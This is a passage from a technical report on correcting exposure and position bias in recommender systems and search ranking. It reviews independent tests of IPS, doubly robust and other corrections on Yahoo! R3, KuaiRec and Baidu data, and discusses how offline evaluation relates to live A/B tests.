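A service faces the same tension when dividing exploration displays among items. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that equal shares waste displays on items that would succeed anyway and on poor items that never will. Their system at Google predicts how many displays a new item needs before the main recommender can take over. Items with poor prospects get fewer displays, in proportion to users' reactions, but still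 get some in case the prediction is wrong. This finds good items more efficiently than equal shares, but the log is not a uniform sample, so developers need the display probabilities to compute unbiased averages.

### Pairs that remain unseen

Even a large random experiment covers few user-item pairs. KuaiRand's 27,285 users and 7,583 videos form about 207 million pairs, and its 1.19 million random insertions cover at most 0.6% of them. A service with a million users and a million items has a trillion pairs. If random displays covered a million new pairs a day, covering all of them would take more than 2,700 years.

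Randomization can still satisfy the support condition, which requires only that every user-item pair have a chance of being shown. A random sample is enough to estimate an item's average rating or to check whether a model overrates a category. Predicting how one person would react to an unseen item still requires a model that draws on data from similar users or items. Developers can use the random data to test that model on items the old recommender would not have shown.

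Some items should be left out of random exposure entirely. A video service shouldn't show violent videos to children to learn whether they would watch. Khan and colleagues note that a uniformly random policy can be unethical or too expensive when some choices are harmful. Leaving such items out doesn't bias the estimated value of a new policy that also never shows them. But a filter can exclude harmless items by mistake, and random displays drawn from the filtered pool will never include them.

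## How the corrections fare in independent and live tests

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who proposed the method they were testing. They chose the datasets and the competing methods, and decided how much to tune each method. Results from other teams are a better guide to what a developer could expect.

Since 2020, the recommender systems conference RecSys has had a track for papers that check earlier work. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviews the track's papers up to 2025. Seventeen of them each reproduce a single earlier work, such as BPR, weighted matrix factorization or neural collaborative filtering. Most of these earlier works are about how to build or compare models, not how to correct for exposure. The track's papers most often use data from MovieLens, Amazon and Last.fm, and those that report how they split the data usually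 split it at random. A random split of an ordinary log gives the test set the same pattern of exposure as the training set, so it can't show whether a correction helps a model estimate relevance more accurately.

The independent evidence therefore comes mainly from papers that propose a new correction and test older ones for comparison. Their authors want the new method to do best but have less reason to care whether an older correction beats the uncorrected model.

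### Older corrections in other teams' tests

*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) reports that IPS and the doubly robust method are highly sensitive to how developers estimate the propensities, and sometimes do worse than plain matrix factorization. Judging by its figures, IPS reduced squared error by about 5% on one dataset and by less than 1% on the other, where it also ranked items slightly worse than the uncorrected model. These gains are far smaller than the 48% that Schnabel and colleagues found on Yahoo! R3 when they used random ratings to set the propensities.

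*Multi-Cause Deconfounding for Recommender Systems with Latent Confounders* (2024) also found propensity weighting unstable. Weights based on item popularity did poorly on its three datasets, and capping them helped only a little. Normalizing and smoothing the weights gave steadier results.

The corrections did better on KuaiRand. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trained models on Kuaishou's ordinary feed and tested them on the randomly inserted videos. IPS and the click loss from Saito and colleagues both beat the uncorrected models. However, the validation data used to choose the models' settings also came from the random insertions, and a service that has never run such an experiment wouldn't have this data.

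### What a few random ratings are worth

Researchers disagree about whether a method may use random-exposure data before the final test. Huang and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 and 20% of those in Coat to estimate propensities. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* allows no method to use such data, so it estimates propensities with logistic regression instead of naive Bayes. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) excludes methods that train on part of the random test set, and takes its validation data from the ordinary log. The same correction can therefore get very different scores in different papers.

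On Yahoo! R3, a small random sample is valuable even without a correction. About 51% of the ratings of random songs are one star, 25% are two, 15% are three, 6% are four and 3% are five, with a mean of 1.83. Predicting this mean for every listener and song would give a mean squared error of about 1.11. The table compares this with the errors that Huang and colleagues report.

| Prediction | Mean squared error, Yahoo! R3 |
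|---|---|
| Each song's average rating in the log | 2.13 |
| Uncorrected matrix factorization | 1.83 |
| Mean of the random ratings, for every song | 1.11 |
| Matrix factorization weighted by rating value | 0.99 |
| Matrix factorization weighted by rating value and item | 0.96 |

A developer with no model could get more than 80% of the improvement from the second row to the last by knowing one number and predicting it for every song. That prediction would be useless for choosing songs because it gives them all the same score. Squared error on this dataset mostly measures whether a model has learned that people dislike most randomly chosen songs.

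Giving every method, including the uncorrected model, the same random sample is fairer than banning random data. A ban would be unfair to methods designed to use such data, and services can collect it, as Kuaishou did for KuaiRand in 2022. The uncorrected model could at least use the sample to adjust its average prediction.

### Five songs out of ten

The benchmarks have other weaknesses. Yahoo! R3 dates from 2006, and Coat has only 290 users. KuaiRec is newer and much larger, but Huang and colleagues left it out of their main tests because 16.3% of the cells in its training table are filled, far more than in a typical log.

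Random test items also include many that no recommender would show. This matters most when researchers measure recall, the share of a user's liked items that a model places near the top of its ranking. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, point out that researchers usually rank only the items in the random sample. In Yahoo! R3, each listener has ten random songs out of 1,000, so ranking in the top five of those ten is roughly equivalent to ranking in the top 500 of the full catalogue, which is further than a listener will scroll.

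Wang and colleagues tested this on KuaiRec, where they could compare a sample with the nearly complete table. They trained many versions of one method with different settings. Across these versions, when they sampled 80 videos per user, recall for the top five of the sample correlated above 0.9 with recall for the top 100 or more of the full catalogue, but below 0.6 with recall for the catalogue's top ten or fewer.

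Their solution is to rank the whole catalogue before looking at the random sample. To estimate recall in the top K, they find the score of the item in place K + 1, then calculate the share of the user's liked random items that score higher. Suppose a listener likes two of their ten random songs, and the model ranks these 30th and 400th in a catalogue of 1,000. The estimated recall for the top 50 is then one half. Because the songs are a random sample, this estimate is right on average for any listener with at least one liked song in the sample.

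They used this measure to retest four corrections. AutoDebias learns its correction from a small random sample, and DNS (dynamic negative sampling) takes its negative examples from unclicked items that the model currently scores highly. All figures are recall for the top five.

| Method | KuaiRec, usual measure | KuaiRec, true recall | KuaiRec, new measure | Yahoo! R3, usual measure | Yahoo! R3, new measure |
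|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.486 | 0.0257 | 0.0267 | 0.709 | 0.0131 |
| IPS | 0.489 | 0.0266 | 0.0273 | 0.657 | 0.0095 |
| Doubly robust | 0.485 | 0.0262 | 0.0267 | 0.720 | 0.0075 |
| AutoDebias | 0.518 | 0.0317 | 0.0323 | 0.809 | 0.0550 |
| DNS | 0.529 | 0.0237 | 0.0245 | 0.833 | 0.0490 |

On KuaiRec, DNS ranked first on the usual measure and last on true recall. The new measure ranked the methods in almost the same order as true recall. IPS and the doubly robust method improved true recall by only 4% and 2%, while AutoDebias improved it by 23%. On Yahoo! R3, the doubly robust method scored slightly above no correction on the usual measure but 43% below it on the new one.

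The Yahoo! R3 figures are less certain than they look. The test used 48,600 random ratings, of which about 4,000 would be fours or fives. If those count as likes, a recall of 0.0131 corresponds to about 50 successes. Listeners who liked none of their ten songs are also excluded, so the average overrepresents people who like a lot of music. The new measure solves the problem of ranking too few items, but it makes the shortage of random ratings more obvious.

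### Correcting for popularity and ratings together

Huang and colleagues' method estimates a propensity for each combination of item and rating. In their main comparison, its squared error was 2.6% lower on Yahoo! R3 and 6.0% lower on Coat than with weights based on the rating alone.

Part of the Yahoo! R3 gain came from the training procedure. The new method alternated between updating the user parameters and the item parameters, while the competing methods updated both at once. When all the methods alternated, the gain fell to 1.4% on Yahoo! R3 but stayed at 5.9% on Coat. On Coat, alternating reduced the error of uncorrected matrix factorization by 7%, slightly more than the gain from the new propensities. A developer who already has weights based on ratings might get as much from better training as from adding a second factor.

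The researchers also simulated logs from KuaiRec in which the chance of observing a rating was

γ × (a value that depends on the rating) + (1 − γ) × (a value that depends on the item)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. Their method allows a different propensity for every combination of rating and item, so its assumptions are true for every value of γ. Methods that use only one factor have correct assumptions only at one end of the range. It's therefore not surprising that the combined method was the most reliable.

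Simulations like this are still useful because the method could have failed even with correct assumptions. It has to estimate thousands of propensities from few random ratings. But the simulation doesn't show how well the method works when something else affects exposure, such as how active a user is or what their friends recommend. A harder test would add a factor that none of the methods include.

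Mansoury and colleagues take a simpler approach that needs no propensities. They replace each rating with its percentile among the item's ratings, so a five counts for less if nearly everyone gave the item a five. Across six recommendation algorithms and four datasets, the method distributed exposure more evenly among items with little loss of accuracy. This is fairer to less popular items, but it doesn't mean the method estimates more accurately what people would like.

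### The Baidu search test

The largest public test of click corrections comes from search. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, released 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks, along with about 7,000 queries for which experts had judged the relevance of the documents. The dataset's creators tried four corrections for position bias, and none did clearly better than training on raw clicks.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to doubt this result. A random ordering of the documents scored higher than every model in the original experiment. The creators had used propensities from another software library instead of estimating them for Baidu, and nearly a fifth of the documents were placeholders. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, trained their own language model to represent queries and documents, and estimated position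 bias in four ways. The estimates agreed and showed that users pay much more attention to the top results.

They then trained ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions. They tuned the learning rate and one other setting for every method, used held-out clicks to decide when to stop training, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the results with features from their own language model. DCG measures how well the top ten documents match the experts' judgements. Click error is the negative log-likelihood of the held-out clicks, and lower is better.

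| What the model trains on | Correction | DCG | Click error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | None | 7.546 | 0.221 |
| Single documents | Two-tower (adds a position effect to the relevance score) | 7.639 | 0.213 |
| Single documents | Expectation-maximization | 7.657 | 0.215 |
| Single documents | IPS | 7.436 | 0.214 |
| Whole lists | None | 7.844 | – |
| Whole lists | IPS | 7.885 | – |
| Whole lists | DLA (learns propensities and relevance together) | 7.890 | – |
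| Pairs of documents | None | 8.233 | – |
| Pairs of documents | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |

Every correction improved click predictions, but none raised DCG by more than 1.5%, and IPS on single documents lowered it. Training on pairs of documents instead of single ones, without any correction, raised DCG by 9%. BM25, an old formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, had a DCG of 9.544 without any training and beat every model in the table. A model trained on clicks with BM25 scores as an input did worse than BM25 alone.

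Hager and colleagues also built corrections into the training of the language model itself, with larger but inconsistent effects. The two-tower correction raised DCG from 7.251 to 7.456, while IPS lowered it to 6.296. The best of the six models, which scored 8.478, was trained on whole lists with no correction. Training each model took about 46 hours on four high-end processors, so the researchers used standard settings instead of tuning them, which may account for some of these differences.

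The researchers consider several explanations other than a lack of position bias, which clearly exists in the data. The clicks come from the top ten results, but the experts also judged documents sampled from the top 1,000 candidates. Only 13% of the judged queries appear in the training data, and these make up less than 0.1% of the training queries. Experts and searchers may also disagree about what is relevant, since a searcher might want something specific that the query doesn't mention. The researchers stress that their findings apply only to this dataset.

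### From search results to recommendations

The mathematics of the Baidu corrections applies directly to recommenders, because many recommender corrections also treat a click as exposure times relevance. Exposure is easier to estimate in search than in recommendation, and the four Baidu estimates agreed with each other, so accurate exposure estimates do not guarantee a better ranking.

The problem with expert judgements applies less to recommenders, because an expert can judge whether a document answers a query but not whether a particular person would enjoy a film. In Yahoo! R3 and Coat, the users themselves rated the random items, so disagreement between experts and users can't explain a poor result there. The mismatch between the top ten and the top 1,000 has a close parallel in recommenders. Correcting for position changes how much each click on a displayed document counts but provides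 no clicks on documents that were never displayed, and recommenders have the same problem with films they never show.

Ren and colleagues found on Yahoo! R3 that training on pairs of items without any correction beat a corrected loss for single items, and another result from Baidu matches this. Developers who compare a corrected model with a weak uncorrected one may credit the correction with an improvement that a different loss would also have given.

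### Scoring a correction on old clicks

Many teams have no random-exposure data or expert judgements, so they test models on held-out clicks. This test favours models that imitate the old system. In the earlier two-item example, more people want item A, but the log has 50 clicks on A and 160 on B because the old system showed B far more often. If a service can recommend only one item, a model that picks B matches 76% of held-out clicks, while a model that correctly picks A matches only 24%.

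*Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap on Coat between scores on ordinary ratings and scores on ratings of randomly chosen items. Biased feedback can also mislead the choice of a model's settings. Islam warns that tuning on raw clicks can select a worse ranking model, and therefore removes the estimated effect of position from the validation clicks before tuning. Weighting the validation data isn't always enough. When Huang and colleagues compared their two training procedures on Yahoo! R3, the procedure with slightly lower weighted validation error had higher error on randomly chosen songs.

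Zhang and colleagues test methods on both ordinary and random data, aiming to improve accuracy on the random data without losing it on the ordinary data. This is a sensible goal for a company that can't accept a drop in clicks, but it may rule out a correction that estimates relevance correctly and therefore fits the ordinary data less well.

Another option is to weight the held-out clicks. Onishi and colleagues describe metrics that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2018. These metrics split the probability of observing an interaction into the probability of exposure and the probability that an exposed user interacts. Dividing each held-out click by its exposure probability makes the metric unbiased if those probabilities are correct. In the example, this recovers the true counts of 500 users who want A and 200 who want B, so A gets 71% of the credit.

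In practice the exposure probabilities are unknown, and these metrics assume the power law described earlier, in which an item with n clicks has exposure proportional to n^γ. The total credit for an item is then proportional to

n / n^γ = n^(1 − γ)

| Assumed exposure | Credit for item A | Credit for item B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both items (γ = 0) | 24% | 76% |
| Square root of clicks (γ = 0.5) | 36% | 64% |
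| Proportional to clicks (γ = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| True exposure | 71% | 29% |

An item's total credit rises with its number of clicks when γ is below 1 and falls when γ is above 1. For a service that recommends the same items to everyone, this kind of metric can therefore only favour popular items, favour unpopular ones or treat all items equally. It can't be used to find which unpopular items deserve more exposure. A personalized model's score also depends on how well it matches items to people, but a model trained with the same popularity weights as the metric will have an advantage whether or not those weights are correct.

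### Agreement with live tests

A live A/B test avoids these problems because real users react to what each version recommends. In the live tests of corrections described earlier, at YouTube and on a large short-video platform, the gains were all below 1%. These figures can't be compared directly with error reductions on Yahoo! R3, since a small increase in viewing time can be worth a lot to a large company. But halving the prediction error on random songs is unlikely to have a similarly large effect on how much people watch.

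There is no general figure for how often offline and live tests agree. Airbnb found offline evaluation too inaccurate and developed two kinds of online test that are faster than A/B tests, described in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025). One of them, interleaving, mixes the results of two rankers in one list and counts which ranker's results users prefer. To check each kind of test, the engineers correlated its estimated gains with those from A/B tests of the same ranking models. They included only models that had changed little or not at all between the two tests, since engineers often adjust a model after seeing its first results.

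A developer could check offline estimates against A/B tests in the same way, but a high correlation wouldn't mean that they always agree on whether a change helps. If the offline estimate of a change's gain were always one percentage point below the live gain, the correlation would be perfect, but every change with a live gain of less than one point would look harmful offline. The comparison would also leave out models that never reached an A/B test, so if engineers drop the ones that do badly offline, they never find out which would have done well with users.

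Offline evaluation is sometimes more accurate than an A/B test at identifying the better of two algorithms. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) explains that offline estimates for two algorithms use the same data, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when the estimates are compared. In an A/B test, each algorithm has its own group of users, so the errors are independent.

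Suppose one algorithm's true click rate is 0.3 percentage points higher than another's. In an A/B test, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 points and the test picks the wrong algorithm about 14% of the time. In the offline comparison, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the errors have a correlation of 0.95, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.16 points and the comparison is wrong only about 3% of the time.

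This calculation assumes that both offline estimates are right on average or wrong by the same amount. If one algorithm mostly recommends items the old system often showed and the other mostly recommends items it rarely showed, the biases in their estimates can differ by more than 0.3 points. The offline comparison could then pick the wrong algorithm almost every time.
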